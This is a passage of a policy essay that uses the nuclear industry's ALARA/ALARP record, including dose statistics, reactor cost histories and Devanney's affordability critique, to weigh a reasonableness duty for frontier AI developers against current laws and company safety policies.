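Feakins and colleagues note that if an existential catastrophe counts as infinitely bad, even a negligible chance of one makes the risk infinite, which would seem to rule out any deployment. They think ALARP eases this problem because it lets a developer go ahead once the cost of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But if the harm is infinite, so is the benefit of making it slightly less likely, and no cost is disproportionate to an infinite benefit. A developer can use ALARP to decide when to stop reducing the risk only if someone has put a finite value on the catastrophe, however large.

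Anthropic's recent experience is a reason to put the duty in law. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". It has since withdrawn that unconditional promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic would prefer third parties to judge safety arguments from every relevant frontier developer.

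GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says that being honest about such constraints is better than keeping promises Anthropic would not follow, but it raises the concern that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. A legal duty would also bind competitors, at least those in the same jurisdiction.

### What happened to doses under ALARA

The best evidence that a reasonableness duty leads to improvement beyond what a fixed limit requires comes from American reactors. The NRC's *Occupational Radiation Exposure at Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors and Other Facilities 2024* gives yearly dose figures starting in 1994, three years after the agency made ALARA binding. The averages below cover workers with a measurable dose and count each worker once, even if they moved between plants.

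| Year | Total dose (person-rem) | Dose per reactor (person-rem) | Average dose per worker (rem) | Dose per megawatt-year of electricity (person-rem) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 21,672 | 203 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| 2004 | 10,368 | 100 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 2014 | 7,125 | 71 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 2024 | 4,903 | 53 | 0.14 | 0.06 |

The total dose fell by 77 percent while the reactors produced nearly a fifth more electricity. The number of workers who received more than 1 rem in a year fell from 4,770 to 374. If the linear model is right, the difference between the 1994 and 2024 totals means about ten fewer expected cancer deaths a year, a benefit worth $87 million at the NRC's value of $5,200 per person-rem.

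The legal limit stayed at 5 rem throughout, and no worker in the series exceeded it. Employers could have let the average worker's dose rise many times over without breaking the limit, so something other than the limit kept doses down.

It's harder to say how much of the decline is due to ALARA. The NRC regards the long decline as a sign that plants are applying ALARA successfully, but it also names other causes. One is that plants have finished the work they began after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Earlier figures fit this explanation. The average dose per reactor rose from 593 person-rem in 1979 to 791 in 1980, according to the NRC's *Occupational radiation exposure at commercial nuclear power reactors 1979* and *Occupational radiation exposure at commercial nuclear power reactors, 1980*. So part of the later fall was probably the end of an unusual burst of work in radioactive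 areas, much of it meant to make accidents less likely.

Plants also spend less time shut down. Workers receive much of their dose during outages, when they open the reactor to refuel it and carry out repairs. At the River Bend plant in Louisiana, they received 293 person-rem in 2023, when the reactor was out of service for 148 days, and 27 in 2024, when it had no outage. The national dose per reactor fell by 14 percent in 2010, which the NRC attributed to an 11 percent drop in outage hours. Owners have a commercial reason to keep outages short, since an idle reactor earns nothing. Between 1994 and 2001, American reactors went from running at 79 percent of their capacity to 91 percent, and the dose per reactor almost halved.

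The record shows that doses can fall far below a limit and stay there under a duty like ALARA. But every American plant was subject to ALARA, so there are no similar plants without the duty to show how far doses would have fallen anyway.

### How close existing rules come

Several laws and company policies already use terms of degree. Some require developers to reduce risk, while others only require them to describe how they address it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation organization METR, collects much of this wording.

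| Rule | Operative words or duty | Does it require risk reduction? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Reduce risks "as far as technically feasible", until what remains is "judged to be acceptable" | Yes, for high-risk uses |
| EU Code of Practice | "define appropriate systemic risk tiers" | Yes, to a level the developer justifies as acceptable |
| California's SB 53 | "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework | Only as far as the developer's own framework promises |
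| New York's RAISE Act | Publish and follow a framework, much as in California | Only as far as the framework promises |
| Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act | Protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable" | Yes |
| US negligence law | Take reasonable care | Indirectly, through damages after harm |
| OpenAI's framework | Deploy only once risks are "sufficiently minimized" | Yes, but voluntarily |
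| Anthropic's policy | Explain whether risks are "justified by corresponding benefits" | It requires an explanation |

Article 9 of the EU AI Act looks most like ALARP. Teichmann maps the Act onto the three British risk bands. Banned uses, such as social scoring, correspond to intolerable risks, and minimal-risk uses, such as spam filters, correspond to broadly acceptable ones. High-risk uses fall in the middle band, and Teichmann concludes that their providers must keep reducing risk until going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

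That conclusion goes beyond the words of the article. "As far as technically feasible" contains no mention of cost, so a literal reader could find it stricter than ALARP. But the requirement that residual risk be "acceptable" could let a provider stop once it reached an acceptable level, even if a cheap improvement remained. European courts and standards bodies will have to decide between these readings.

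Article 9 also applies to the wrong systems for addressing catastrophic risk, since it covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and running power grids. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues explain in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that the Act treats the most capable general-purpose models separately, as models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is capable enough for this category if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

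Developers of those models can follow the Code of Practice to show compliance with the Act. Under Measure 4.1 of the Code, they define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. According to the Future of Life Institute, they must also justify their thresholds and leave a margin for uncertainty and for safeguards that fail. This goes beyond disclosure because the developer must reduce the risk to the threshold it set, but Measure 4.1 does not require it to reduce the risk any further.

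California's SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own framework, so a promise to reduce risk becomes enforceable once the developer publishes it. But the law doesn't set how much the framework must promise, so a developer can comply by publishing a weak framework and sticking to it.

New York's legislature went further in June 2025 when it passed the RAISE Act, which would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that replaced this prohibition with duties close to California's.

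Britain may already have a reasonableness duty that covers AI companies. Section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires every employer to run its business so that, so far as is reasonably practicable, it does not expose people who don't work for it to risks to their health or safety. On its face, this applies to a frontier AI developer in London as much as to a chemical plant. A prosecutor would still have to show that the danger came from the way the company ran its business, and a court might hesitate to convict if the immediate cause was a stranger misusing a model. The Act's wording is a useful precedent, but the Act may not be enough on its own.

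American negligence law applies similar reasoning after harm has occurred. Kierans and colleagues stress that courts judge a defendant by what was reasonable, even if the whole industry did less. In a 1932 case, a tugboat had no working radio receiver, which was normal at the time. The court compared the price of a receiver with the value of the cargo lost because the tugboat lacked one, and found a breach of the duty of care. Kierans and colleagues infer that voluntary standards, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST, already have some legal force, because a judge can use them to decide what a careful developer would have done.

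Negligence law is poorly suited to catastrophes because someone has to survive to sue and the defendant has to be able to pay. Congress faced the payment problem with nuclear accidents, and in 1957 it capped operators' liability at the insurance available to the industry. As Kierans and colleagues observe, the cap does not limit the harm itself. A reasonableness duty that regulators could enforce before an accident would not depend on the developer's ability to pay for the damage.

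The company policies also use words of degree, but each company decides what they mean. In OpenAI's phrase, "minimized" suggests reducing risk as far as possible, while "sufficiently" lets the company choose where to stop. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months explaining whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, which is a different test from ALARP. Suppose a model brings benefits worth $10 billion and carries risks worth $1 billion, and a $5 million safeguard would halve those risks. The model passes Anthropic's test without the safeguard, because its benefits far exceed its risks. ALARP would still require the safeguard, because it costs $5 million and removes $500 million of risk.

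Anthropic's separate roadmap of safety goals, which it promises to make more demanding over time, is closer in spirit to ALARP. The company describes them as public goals rather than hard commitments.

### An ALARP argument inside a safety case

A developer whose safety case is built on a risk threshold mainly has to show that the risk is below that threshold. In an ALARP safety case, the developer also has to show that it has left out no reasonably practicable measure, so it has to describe the measures it decided against as well as those it took.

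Feakins and colleagues give an example involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The hazard is that a model's training data includes information about such weapons, and the data is too vast for the developer to remove all of that information. The developer trains the model on human ratings of its answers so that it learns to refuse dangerous requests. This works imperfectly, so the developer adds deliberative alignment to reduce the remaining risk. Training on human ratings also tends to make models sycophantic, meaning too eager to agree with the user. The "risk owner", the person or company responsible for the decision, may accept that side effect.

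The example covers the hazard, the measures taken and the risk accepted. A full ALARP argument would also cover the rejected options. Below is what such an argument might look like for a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. The options and decisions are invented, though several of the safeguards resemble ones Anthropic already uses.

| Option | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
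| Filter dangerous biology out of the training data | Adopt in part | Removes the most dangerous material, but nobody can find all of it |
| Train the model to refuse dangerous requests | Adopt | Cheap, though determined users sometimes get around it |
| Screen requests and answers with a separate classifier | Adopt | Catches many requests that get past the refusals |
| Verify the identity of users who need advanced biology | Adopt | Modest cost, and researchers can still use the model |
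| Have staff approve every answer about biology | Reject | Cost and delay grossly disproportionate to the extra safety once the classifier is running |
| Block all questions about biology | Reject | Would end medical and educational use for little extra safety |

A skeptical reviewer would spend most of their time on the last two rows. They might accept that staff cannot approve every answer but ask why staff don't review the few that the classifier flags as suspicious. The developer would then have to add that option or explain what is wrong with it. A reviewer who only had to check whether the risk was below a threshold would have less reason to raise the point.

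Feakins and colleagues criticize existing safety cases for frontier models because they concentrate on the decision to deploy. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that crash-free tests are only part of the evidence. Leaving the ALARP analysis until the end would also distort the costs. Filtering the training data is fairly cheap before training begins, but once the model is finished, it means training the model again, and the developer can truthfully say that the cost is enormous. A regulator would have to require developers to consider their options before training, because otherwise they would benefit from thinking about safety late.

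### The missing codes of practice

The most practical objection to this argument is that ALARP usually relies on established good practice, and frontier AI has little of it. A British factory owner choosing a machine guard usually looks up the standard for that machine rather than calculating the guard's value, and the inspector checks that they followed it. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that AI lacks such standards. Carmakers can derive their safety requirements from an international standard, ISO 26262, but AI developers have no equivalent. Without agreed standards, each developer would have to argue from first principles, and inspectors would have to judge unfamiliar kinds of argument. American plants had similar trouble telling when they had done enough, even though they could measure a dose.

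Supporters of the duty can answer that it came before most of the codes, and that the judges in *Edwards v National Coal Board* applied it without a formula. Habli and colleagues add that the more novel, uncertain and critical a system is, the more detailed its safety argument should be. On that view, a lack of codes makes the duty harder to apply but not unworkable. This seems right when a regulator oversees a handful of very large developers, but it would be much less convincing if the regulator had thousands of firms to inspect.

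Developers have also begun to publish safety policies that codes could draw on. METR found such policies from twelve companies. All twelve included deployment safeguards, and eleven included measures to prevent theft of the model. Feakins and colleagues compare the companies' tiers of safeguards with the "safety integrity levels" that engineers use elsewhere, which require more reliable safeguards against greater risks, and suggest writing industry standards for each tier.

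So far the companies agree mainly on which topics their frameworks should cover. In a November 2025 comparison, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had not explained in detail how they chose their thresholds. It found no public framework from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

An ALARP duty could help fill the gap if regulators collected the lists of rejected options and published them without the sensitive details. If one developer showed that a safeguard was affordable, the next developer facing the same hazard would have to explain why it could not use that safeguard too.

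## The case that the duty has no stopping point, and the nuclear cost record

A company with a duty to keep risk "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) may stop adding safety measures when the next one would cost too much. Jack Devanney, a prominent critic of ALARA, argues that American regulators counted a cost as too much only if the nuclear industry couldn't survive paying it, so the industry had to spend every saving it made on more safety. Under the same interpretation, an AI developer with far more money could have to spend far more. Devanney is right that a duty interpreted this way has no natural stopping point. The cost record doesn't support the view that ALARA itself made American reactors expensive, though safety regulation as a whole probably contributed a lot to their cost.

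### If "reasonable" means affordable

Devanney, whose company ThorCon is developing a reactor for Indonesia, bases his argument on the words "reasonably achievable". He argues that if a plant can pay for a safety measure and still compete with other sources of electricity, the measure is obviously achievable, and a regulator can hardly call it unreasonable. The regulator therefore never asks whether a measure is worth its cost, only whether the industry can afford it.

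Suppose a reactor could produce electricity for $35 a megawatt-hour while coal plants charge $50. These figures are close to those in Devanney's book, *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop* (2020). The regulator can add $15 of requirements before customers switch to coal. Once it has, if engineers find a way to save $5, another $5 of safety measures becomes affordable. The regulator then requires those measures too, and nuclear power again costs $50, the same as coal.

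| Situation | Cost before added requirements | Coal price | Added requirements | Final cost of nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $35 | $50 | $15 | $50 |
| Engineers save $5 | $30 | $50 | $20 | $50 |
| Coal becomes expensive | $30 | $80 | $50 | $80 |
| Coal becomes cheap again | $30 | $50 | $50 | $80 |

In Devanney's account, the last two rows describe what happened in the 1970s and 1980s. Fossil fuel prices soared and nuclear costs rose with them. When coal became cheaper again, the nuclear requirements stayed, and utilities stopped ordering reactors. Critics call this a regulatory ratchet, because regulators keep adding requirements and seldom remove them.

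A cost-benefit test would prevent all of this. If the measures worth their cost add $4 a megawatt-hour, the reactor's electricity costs $39, or $34 after the engineers' saving, whatever the price of coal.

The argument therefore depends on whether regulators used an affordability test. Devanney says that an applicant may not argue that a measure costs more than its benefit, but the written rules don't support him. Both the legal definition of ALARA and the NRC's 1975 price of $1,000 per person-rem call for comparing costs with benefits. He has a better case about practice, since the NRC now admits that plants spent well above the official price. Even so, a plant that spends $20,000 to avoid a person-rem has overspent by a definite amount rather than spent everything it could afford.

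His examples don't quite fit either. In one, from the nuclear engineer Ted Rockwell, a forklift at a federal laboratory in Idaho dribbled water from a spent-fuel pool onto a road. The laboratory dug up the forklift's whole half-mile path, and a contractor repaved it with local slag that was more radioactive than the material it replaced. This wasted money, but the laboratory did it because its rules classed pool water as a hazardous contaminant. A competent ALARA calculation would have favored leaving the road alone.

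Devanney also blames ALARA for paperwork that requires more staff. A one-gigawatt American plant typically employs at least 700 people. Three Spanish plants of that size normally employ 850 between them, and they ran on 120 when the COVID-19 pandemic kept everyone else at home. But Spain applies ALARA too, so the principle can't explain why American plants employ so many more people. The pandemic figure is also a poor guide to normal staffing, because a plant can postpone maintenance and training for a few months but not for years.

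### Crawford, Works in Progress and Epstein

Jason Crawford (2021), who writes about the history of technology, summarizes Devanney's book and explains why regulators might behave this way even if they aren't hostile to nuclear power. Officials get no credit when a new plant opens but take the blame if something goes wrong. The NRC also charges applicants nearly $300 an hour to review their designs, so slower reviews bring in more money. Crawford says that, by the logic of ALARA, regulators have not done their job if nuclear power becomes cheap.

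Crawford finds the book compelling but doesn't endorse all of it. He wanted a clearer breakdown of the cost of nuclear electricity into construction, operation and interest, and an explanation of how utilities behave when the law guarantees their profits. Both matter here, because a utility that can pass its costs on to customers has little reason to resist expensive demands.

*The bad science behind expensive nuclear* (Works in Progress, 2025) presents the affordability test as official policy. It claims that after 1975 the NRC would not license a plant until the applicant showed that further shielding or processing equipment would make the plant lose money. That claim is hard to reconcile with the $1,000 price the NRC adopted the same year.

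The article's British example is much stronger. GE Hitachi wanted to build reactors in Wales using a design already operating in Japan. Over four and a half years, the British regulator demanded changes such as large, costly filters on all the air ducts in the reactor and turbine buildings. According to the company, the reduction in routine exposure was 0.0001 millisieverts (0.01 millirem) a year, about what a person gets from eating a banana.

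Suppose a million people, far more than live near the site, each avoided 0.01 millirem a year. The total would be 10 person-rem, worth $52,000 a year at the current American value of $5,200 per person-rem. Even with a disproportion factor of 10, which is high by British standards, routine doses alone would justify spending no more than $520,000 a year. The regulator also wanted the ventilation to work better in an accident, and that benefit could be larger. The article treats that improvement as unnecessary because the design already had a separate safety system for accidents. If that is right, regulators used a reasonableness duty to demand a change that a short calculation would have ruled out.

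In *To unleash nuclear, the NRC must reject LNT, not just ALARA*, Alex Epstein says ALARA makes developers spend "tens to hundreds of millions of dollars" on unnecessary features at a single plant, and calls this a major reason nuclear power is so expensive to build in America. But the two newest American reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, cost about $17.5 billion each. If ALARA added $500 million to one of them, that would be less than 3 percent of its cost.

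Epstein mainly criticizes the linear no-threshold model. He would raise the public dose limit as much as fiftyfold and require no further reductions below it. His essay cites an estimate that abandoning the model would save tens of billions of dollars by 2050. Those savings would come largely from the looser limit, so they don't measure the cost of a duty to reduce doses below a limit.

### What American reactors cost

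The most widely cited cost history is a 2016 paper by Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus, *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*. They use "overnight" costs, which leave out interest, as if the plant had been built overnight. The first three rows below give their figures for American reactors in 2010 dollars, and the last row is a rough conversion for comparison.

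| Reactors | Overnight cost per kilowatt of capacity |
|---|---|
| Begun about 1967 | $600 to $900 |
| Begun about 1972 and finished before the Three Mile Island accident | $1,800 to $2,500 |
| Begun 1968 to 1978 and finished after the accident | $1,800 to $11,000, mostly $3,000 to $6,000 |
| Vogtle 3 and 4, finished in 2023 and 2024 | About $8,000 or more |

Vogtle's owners first expected to pay $14 billion and ended up paying about $35 billion, or nearly $16,000 per kilowatt. That figure includes interest and inflation since 2010. Halving it to remove both, which probably takes off too much, leaves $8,000 per kilowatt, around ten times the cost of the reactors that utilities began in 1967.

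Figures that ignore inflation can make the earlier rise look worse than it was. Critics often cite the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee, which was planned at $300 million in 1968 and had cost $1.7 billion by 1981. Overall prices more than doubled over that period, so the real cost rose by a factor of between two and three, which is still a severe overrun.

Utilities did no better when they built the same design repeatedly. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020), a study by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), examined 107 American plants. It found that costs more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled, whereas planners usually assume they will fall by 1 to 10 percent. The four most common standard designs all became more expensive as utilities built more of them, and for three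 of them the first plant was the cheapest.

### Where the money went

Eash-Gates and colleagues divided the cost of a common Westinghouse plant into 61 accounts to find out why costs rose between 1976 and 1987. The reactor design stayed the same, but utilities paid far more for people to plan, check and manage its construction. Indirect costs, which include head-office engineering, on-site supervision, temporary buildings, and payroll taxes and insurance, made up 72 percent of the increase. Direct costs, meaning materials, equipment and the labor to install them, made up the rest.

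The 72 percent is related to safety rules. In 1988, the federal database that supplied the figures listed several explanations, beginning with the spread of safety regulations, codes and standards. The others were design changes during construction that forced crews to redo work, managers' preoccupation with inspections, and poor morale. New rules probably contributed to all of these problems, but so did utilities that started building before they had finished the design.

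The MIT team then tracked the cost of one structure to 2017. This was the containment building, the airtight shell of steel and concrete that keeps radioactive material inside during an accident. The building's direct cost per unit of capacity more than doubled, and 80 percent of the rise came after 1987. By then Westinghouse had developed a reactor that relied on natural air circulation for emergency cooling. Its design needed a gap between the steel and the concrete, so each layer had to support itself, and the steel became five times as thick.

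About 30 percent of the increase in containment costs came from safety inspectors and quality checks interfering with construction. Safety's true share is probably higher, because engineers also had safety in mind when they redesigned the building. But containment made up only 3 to 4 percent of a plant's total cost in 1976 and 1987, so the 30 percent figure doesn't measure safety's share of the cost increase for whole plants.

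Slow work was another large cause. Eash-Gates and colleagues measured how much steel and concrete a crew installed per hour. In American construction generally, the rate fell by about 14 percent over the period they studied, while at nuclear sites it fell five to six times as fast. The steepest drop came between 1979 and 1980, just after Three Mile Island. In interviews, skilled workers said they were unproductive for 75 percent of their hours, mainly because they lacked materials or tools, worked in overcrowded areas or had to wait for other crews. More recently, at Vogtle and at an abandoned project in South Carolina, crews placed concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than the rate assumed in industry guidelines.

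These figures exclude interest, and that omission answers part of Crawford's question. Interest made up about 35 percent of the total cost of plants begun in the mid-1960s and about 65 percent for those begun in the mid-1970s. At those shares, a $1 billion construction bill would become $1.5 billion with interest for an earlier plant and nearly $2.9 billion for a later one. High interest rates and longer construction each explain some of the difference. A rule that delayed a plant by a year could therefore cost far more than the equipment it required. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 1979 that each month of delay added the equivalent of $44 million in 2025 dollars, about half of it interest.

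### How much of the rise came from ALARA

Costs began to climb before the NRC adopted ALARA in 1975. Devanney's own charts, as Crawford reproduces them, show costs falling until about 1970 and then rising. By 1974, government auditors had found 23 places at Sequoyah where changed requirements forced the builders to add something or to tear out and rebuild existing work. Some of the early increase may reflect the "as low as practicable" wording that regulators proposed in 1970. A reactor begun in 1972 was also usually still under construction in 1975, so ALARA could have affected its cost. But the NRC made ALARA binding for workers' doses only in 1991, after utilities had finished nearly all of today's reactors.

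Nordhaus, who co-wrote the 2016 cost history, argues in the Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* that costs rose in two jumps. The first followed a 1971 court ruling on the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland. The ruling made the Atomic Energy Commission review the environmental effects of reactors much more thoroughly, and licensing stopped while the commission rewrote its rules. Reactors finished under the new rules cost about 25 percent more than earlier ones and took over two years longer.

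Costs jumped much more after the Three Mile Island accident. Reactors under construction at the time had a median cost 2.8 times that of reactors finished before it, and their median construction time was 2.2 times as long. These comparisons can't separate the effect of new rules from that of other changes, such as the price of labor and materials. Nordhaus accepts that those prices mattered, along with a lack of standardization and utilities' indifference to costs they could pass on. Another study, by Michel Berthélemy and Lina Escobar Rangel, found that standardizing designs reduced costs in France and the United States, while changing them raised costs. Even so, it is hard to explain why costs nearly tripled just after the NRC issued hundreds of new requirements without giving regulation a large share of the blame.

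But neither jump came from the duty to keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable. The Calvert Cliffs ruling concerned environmental review, and the rules after Three Mile Island mostly concerned accidents.

| Source of cost | Main purpose | Did it come from ALARA? |
|---|---|---|
| Extra shielding and air filters | Lower routine doses | Largely |
| Restraints for pipes that might break suddenly | Limit damage in an accident | No |
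| Double containment and backup cooling | Prevent or contain a meltdown | No |
| Detailed records of concrete and steel work | Prove that the structure is sound | No |
| Rebuilding finished work | Meet a rule that changed during construction | Only if the new rule concerned doses |
| Interest during delays | Pay lenders | Only if dose rules caused the delay |

A defender of Devanney could reply that accident rules and ALARA both come from the belief that small doses of radiation are dangerous. If small doses were harmless, regulators could worry less about accidents that release a little radiation. Three Mile Island is a good test. By the NRC's estimate, which Nordhaus cites, the accident gave about 2 million people an average dose of 2 millirem. That adds up to 4,000 person-rem, or two or three expected cancer deaths under the linear model. At $5,200 per person-rem, preventing those doses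 would be worth about $21 million, far less than the extra cost of the reactors that followed.

That comparison doesn't show that the new rules were a mistake, because the NRC wanted to prevent a worse accident, in which the containment failed. The value of the rules depends on how likely such an accident was and how much harm it would have done, and the official price for routine doses is of little use in estimating either.

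Devanney sometimes uses "ALARA" for any safety regulation that lacks a cost test. His argument is stronger on that wider meaning, because builders in the 1970s had little protection from expensive changes in requirements. The NRC's present backfit rule, which limits such changes, dates from the 1980s and came too late for most of the reactors in the table. But this argument blames regulators' freedom to change requirements without weighing the cost, rather than the duty to reduce doses.

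### South Korea and France

ALARA alone doesn't seem to explain America's high nuclear costs. South Korea also applies it, but in 2013 could still build reactors for about $2,500 per kilowatt, according to Devanney's book. Nordhaus credits Korea's low costs more to state ownership and central planning than to standardization. The Korean utility built nine imported reactors of three different designs before it settled on a standard Korean one, and he notes that these early reactors cost about as much as many of the later ones.

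Devanney replies that South Korea's political system restrains its nuclear regulator. The regulator answers to the prime minister, whom the president appoints. If a nuclear company dislikes a ruling, its chief executive can complain to a former classmate who is close to the president, and the responsible official may soon regret it. Devanney says regulation changed abruptly when an anti-nuclear president took office in 2017 and again under a pro-nuclear successor in 2022. He adds that the ratchet works slowly, since each tightening becomes the minimum for the next applicant, and that nobody knows what Korean reactors would cost without ALARA.

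The last point is fair, but it applies equally to his own argument, because nobody knows what American reactors would have cost without ALARA either. His account of Korean politics also weakens his case. If a determined government can hold ALARA in check, regulators don't have to make the industry spend everything it can afford, as long as someone has the power to overrule them. Having a company phone the president's friends is a bad way to arrange that, particularly if the company could cause a catastrophe.

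France restrained its regulators differently. In the 1960s, a small group of engineers, safety experts and military scientists approved reactors in secret, which British and American observers called "French cooking". According to Works in Progress, France had no codified technical rules for nuclear safety until the end of the 1970s, and its government resisted the ratchet until the 2011 Fukushima disaster. France built most of its reactors under this system. West Germany chose strict standards, public consultation and court review. By one 1981 estimate, these were holding up investment worth about $53 billion in 2025 dollars.

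But French costs also rose, though more slowly than American ones. Each new class of reactor cost more than the last, even though builders had some success in cutting costs when they repeated a design. The newest French design, the EPR, has two containment structures and four independent backup cooling systems. Nordhaus estimates that it needs about twice as much steel and cement per unit of capacity as any earlier commercial reactor. This pattern fits an explanation based on accident rules, changing designs and weak cost control better than one based on ALARA.

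### What the NRC expects to save

In July 2026 the NRC estimated that its proposed changes to radiation protection would save the industry about $9.53 million a year, the agency itself about $704,000, and state regulators $244,000. Critics who disagree about almost everything else find the industry figure embarrassingly small. Epstein calls it tiny and concludes that the agency should have rejected the linear model. In the Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework* (2026), former Environmental Protection Agency officials calculate that the industry would save an average of about $560 for each of more than 17,000 licenses, and they doubt that this will bring about a nuclear renaissance.

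The estimate covers the whole package of changes, including new ways to calculate doses and fewer reports, so the part due to dropping ALARA must be smaller still. It covers hospitals, laboratories and industrial users as well as power plants. The NRC separately expects licensees to save about 37,000 hours of paperwork a year. Nearly 90 percent of that is in industrial radiography, where technicians use radioactive sources to look for flaws in metal. The agency expects no net change in paperwork under its main rules for power reactors.

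If all $9.53 million went to the country's 90 or so working reactors, each would save roughly $100,000 a year. This is good evidence that repealing ALARA would save existing plants little, but weaker evidence that ALARA costs them little, because every change in the proposal is voluntary. A plant could keep its present ALARA program under the new rules, so the estimate would leave out any overspending that the NRC expects to continue.

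The figure doesn't measure what ALARA added to past construction costs. Owners have already paid for the shielding and filters in existing plants, and changing the rules can't refund that money. The estimate also excludes rework in the 1970s and interest on reactors that took years longer than planned. Any gain from simpler designs would come mainly at future plants, and the NRC says it couldn't put precise numbers on some of the benefits. McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power*, reports that the agency's chairman expects no major changes at existing large reactors but thinks companies could develop smaller ones faster under clearer rules.

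The Environmental Protection Network asks the NRC to name projects that ALARA delayed, and points out that most construction happens before any operating source of radiation is on site. Engineers still have to design the shielding in advance, so the rule could slow a project before construction begins. But if ALARA were a major obstacle to new reactors, the NRC should be able to give some examples.

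### An affordability test for AI developers

Some writers have already drawn lessons for AI from nuclear power, though they don't name ALARA. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson comes closest to Devanney in his 2023 essay *Why am I not terrified of AI?*. He argues that opponents of nuclear power drove up its cost on the principle that if it was cheap enough to compete, it could not yet be safe enough, which increased dependence on fossil fuels. He worries that people who try to stop AI could be just as sincere and do just as much harm. The investor Marc Andreessen, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), blames the precautionary principle for holding back nuclear power and argues that slowing AI down will lead to deaths.

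Neither of them is discussing a duty to take reasonable precautions, so predicting how ALARA would work from their warnings takes a further step. That step is easy if "reasonable" means affordable, because frontier developers' revenues run to tens of billions of dollars a year. Suppose a regulator wants a developer with $50 billion in annual sales to adopt a safeguard that costs $2 billion a year. That is 4 percent of the developer's revenue, so the safeguard would pass an affordability test even if it barely reduced the risk. If sales doubled, the regulator could demand another $2 billion a year of safeguards, even though nobody had learned anything new about the danger.

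Revenue overstates what a developer can spare, because training and running models is expensive. But a developer that loses money can still pay for safeguards as long as its investors keep funding it, so what counts as reasonable would depend on investor sentiment.

Competition might not limit the duty either. In Devanney's account, a nuclear regulator has to stop raising costs when customers are about to switch to coal. If every domestic frontier developer had the same duty, customers could escape the extra cost only by using a foreign developer's model or one they could download and run themselves. The regulator's stopping point would then depend on how good those alternatives were rather than on how dangerous the regulated model was.

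A cost-benefit test avoids these problems by comparing the safeguard's cost with the harm it prevents. The table applies each test to the $2 billion safeguard, using a disproportion factor of 10 for the British version.

| Expected harm prevented each year | Affordability test | Plain cost-benefit test | Gross disproportion test |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | Required | Not required | Not required |
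| $500 million | Required | Not required | Required |
| $10 billion | Required | Required | Required |

The developer's sales don't affect the last two columns. The duty could still be very demanding, because a safeguard that cut the yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by one percentage point would prevent $10 billion of expected harm a year. But the developer would be paying because its model was dangerous, and a developer with a harmless model could stop much sooner. This only works if somebody can estimate the harm prevented, which is far harder for AI than for a lead shield.

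Defenders of ALARA make the same reply about nuclear power. The Environmental Protection Network wants the NRC to add explicit stopping points and cost-benefit criteria to its guidance instead of repealing the duty. According to Fortune (2026), Katy Huff, a former US assistant secretary for nuclear energy, had expected the agency to keep ALARA and clarify what "reasonable" means, though she is open to the replacement.

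However, American plants already had an official dollar value for avoiding a person-rem of radiation exposure and spent more than that anyway, so an AI law would need more than a formula. It could forbid the regulator to penalize a developer for omitting a safeguard that fails the cost-benefit test, and it could give developers a way to appeal. Devanney proposes something similar for nuclear power. As Crawford describes the plan, panels of arbitrators would hear disputes with the regulator, and firm dose limits that balance risk against benefit would replace ALARA.

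The law should also control when requirements can change. Utilities lost a great deal of money because regulators changed the rules for half-built plants, and an AI developer could also lose a great deal if a regulator changed them during a long training run. A regulator could settle most requirements before training starts and reserve later changes for serious, unforeseen dangers.

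## The case that the duty is too weak for catastrophe

Devanney complains that a duty to keep reducing risk requires endless spending. People who want a fixed limit, prior approval or a ban worry instead that the duty is too weak, because a developer that has taken every reasonable precaution has complied and can keep building, even if its model is still very dangerous. British practice largely answers this objection by adding a maximum level of risk that companies may not exceed, whatever it would cost to reduce the risk. But nobody has set such a maximum for AI, and no developer could now prove that a frontier model is below a strict one.

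### What a reasonable developer may still do

Suppose a developer has adopted every safeguard anyone knows how to build, and its model still has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe that would do $10 trillion in damage. The developer has met its duty and may release the model, as it could even if the remaining chance were one in 20.

A court could try to close this gap by treating non-release as one more precaution. Withholding the model would prevent $10 billion of expected harm a year but forgo the model's benefits. If those are worth $50 billion a year, withholding it would cost five times as much as the harm it prevents. The developer could then release the model if the disproportion factor were 3, but not if it were 10. So the duty might stop a dangerous model, but it would let a developer impose more danger on everyone else when the model is more valuable.

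That calculation also leaves out who gains and who loses. A developer's owners and customers get much of the benefit, while the dead could include people who have never used AI and had no say in its release. Radiation law does distinguish between such groups, allowing a worker, who chose the job and is paid for it, fifty times the dose it allows a neighbor of the plant. Everyone in the world is in the neighbor's position when it comes to an AI catastrophe, and nobody can move away. This is a good reason for a public authority, rather than the company, to decide how much risk people bear. It doesn't mean that every person must consent, since no country requires that for roads or power stations, and many of the people at risk would also benefit from new medicines.

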